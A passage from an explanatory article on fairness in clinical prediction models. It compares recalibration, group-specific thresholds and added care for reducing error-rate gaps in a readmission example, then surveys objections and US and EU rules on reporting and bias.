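Recalibration makes the predicted risks more accurate, but it doesn't require the error rates to be equal, so it can widen the gap. For the opioid classifier, recalibration reduced the FNR gap from 0.15 to 0.03, and separate thresholds reduced it to 0.04. The simulated results suggest that a hospital can't rely on recalibration to narrow the gap. They are weaker evidence of how well separate thresholds would work in practice, because the simulation had large gaps (0.51 on average) and did not use notes.

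*Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* reports that adjusting thresholds reduced gaps between gender identity groups in a model that detects stigmatizing language in MIMIC-IV clinical notes.

Equalizing both error rates can make the model worse for everyone. In Tomar's census simulations, equalized-odds thresholds lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both in the whole population and in the worst-off combination of race and sex. On a measure that gives both outcomes equal weight, the losses were 5.7 and 3.2 points, respectively. When these thresholds narrowed a race or sex gap, accuracy stayed within one point of the original model's in only 1.7% of cases.

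A group's best possible combination of FNR and FPR depends on how well the model ranks its members by risk. In the readmission example, suppose the model can find 53% of Hispanic readmissions and 60% of White readmissions at an FPR of 0.20. To equalize both rates at that FPR, the hospital would have to deliberately miss 63 more White patients.

It could instead equalize only the FNR, by lowering the threshold for Hispanic patients until the model misses 40% of their readmissions. This would find 32 more readmissions and might add 138 false alarms, which would raise the group's FPR from 0.15 to 0.26. Each extra case found would take about five more calls.

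Another option is to keep the model as it is and change the care patients receive. Liu and colleagues suggest an additional test or an earlier review for patients whom a model tends to miss. The hospital could phone every patient who prefers Spanish. If the model already flags 90 of the 600, the hospital would make 510 more calls and reach all 64 missed readmissions, or about eight calls for each. This takes more calls per missed readmission than lowering the threshold, but it reaches twice as many missed patients and does not depend on accurate ethnicity records.

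### Objections to separate thresholds

Many people object to separate thresholds because two patients with the same score would receive different care on account of their ethnicity. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the same score means the same risk in both groups. In the example, the model underestimates the risk of Hispanic patients, so a Hispanic patient with a score of 17% may be as likely to return as a White patient with a score of 20%. A lower threshold for Hispanic patients then treats equal risks equally. Lowering it further would treat patients with equal risks differently and would need a separate justification.

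Another worry is that the practice treats race as a biological fact. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* notes growing scrutiny of models that use race as an input. Kumar and Rose give the example of a heart failure equation, still in use, that estimates a lower risk of death for a Black patient than for an otherwise identical non-Black patient. That equation could lead to less care, whereas a lower threshold for an under-served group would add care. But the same technique can have either effect, and a threshold that made sense for one model could do harm after the model is updated.

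Separate thresholds by ethnicity also require the hospital to decide which threshold to use for people with several ethnicities or none on record. Roy and colleagues conclude that separate thresholds need explicit legal, ethical and clinical governance. A threshold based on preferred language or note length would avoid some of these difficulties and be closer to the cause of the gap in this example. It could still disadvantage another group, so it needs its own audit.

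The legal objection to setting thresholds by ethnicity is that the hospital would be using ethnicity to decide who gets a service. The usual reply is that it does so to correct a discriminatory error. This reply is stronger if the hospital can document the error, has tried other remedies and withdraws no care from anyone else. It could still fail, so a hospital should get legal advice before it sets such thresholds.

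### Reporting guidelines and law

Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key sociodemographic groups, and describe what they did about fairness. TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, adapts the guideline to large language models. Neither sets a maximum performance gap between groups. Kumar and Rose point out that under most guidelines, researchers need only discuss, not test, whether their results would hold elsewhere.

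In the United States, a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits healthcare providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through decision support tools. Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, national origin or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A tool with thresholds set by ethnicity would probably fall under this duty. It is less clear whether the duty covers a model that only infers ethnicity from notes, but the general ban on discrimination still applies.

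Federal certification rules issued in 2024 for health-record software require vendors to show users certain facts about the predictive tools they supply, including how they tested them for fairness. In December 2025 the federal health IT office (ASTP) proposed removing these requirements. The Food and Drug Administration regulates some prediction software as medical devices, and its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends reporting performance by subgroup.

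In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process ethnicity data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's high-risk rules and widening this permission, so a hospital or developer should check the text in force when it plans its audit.
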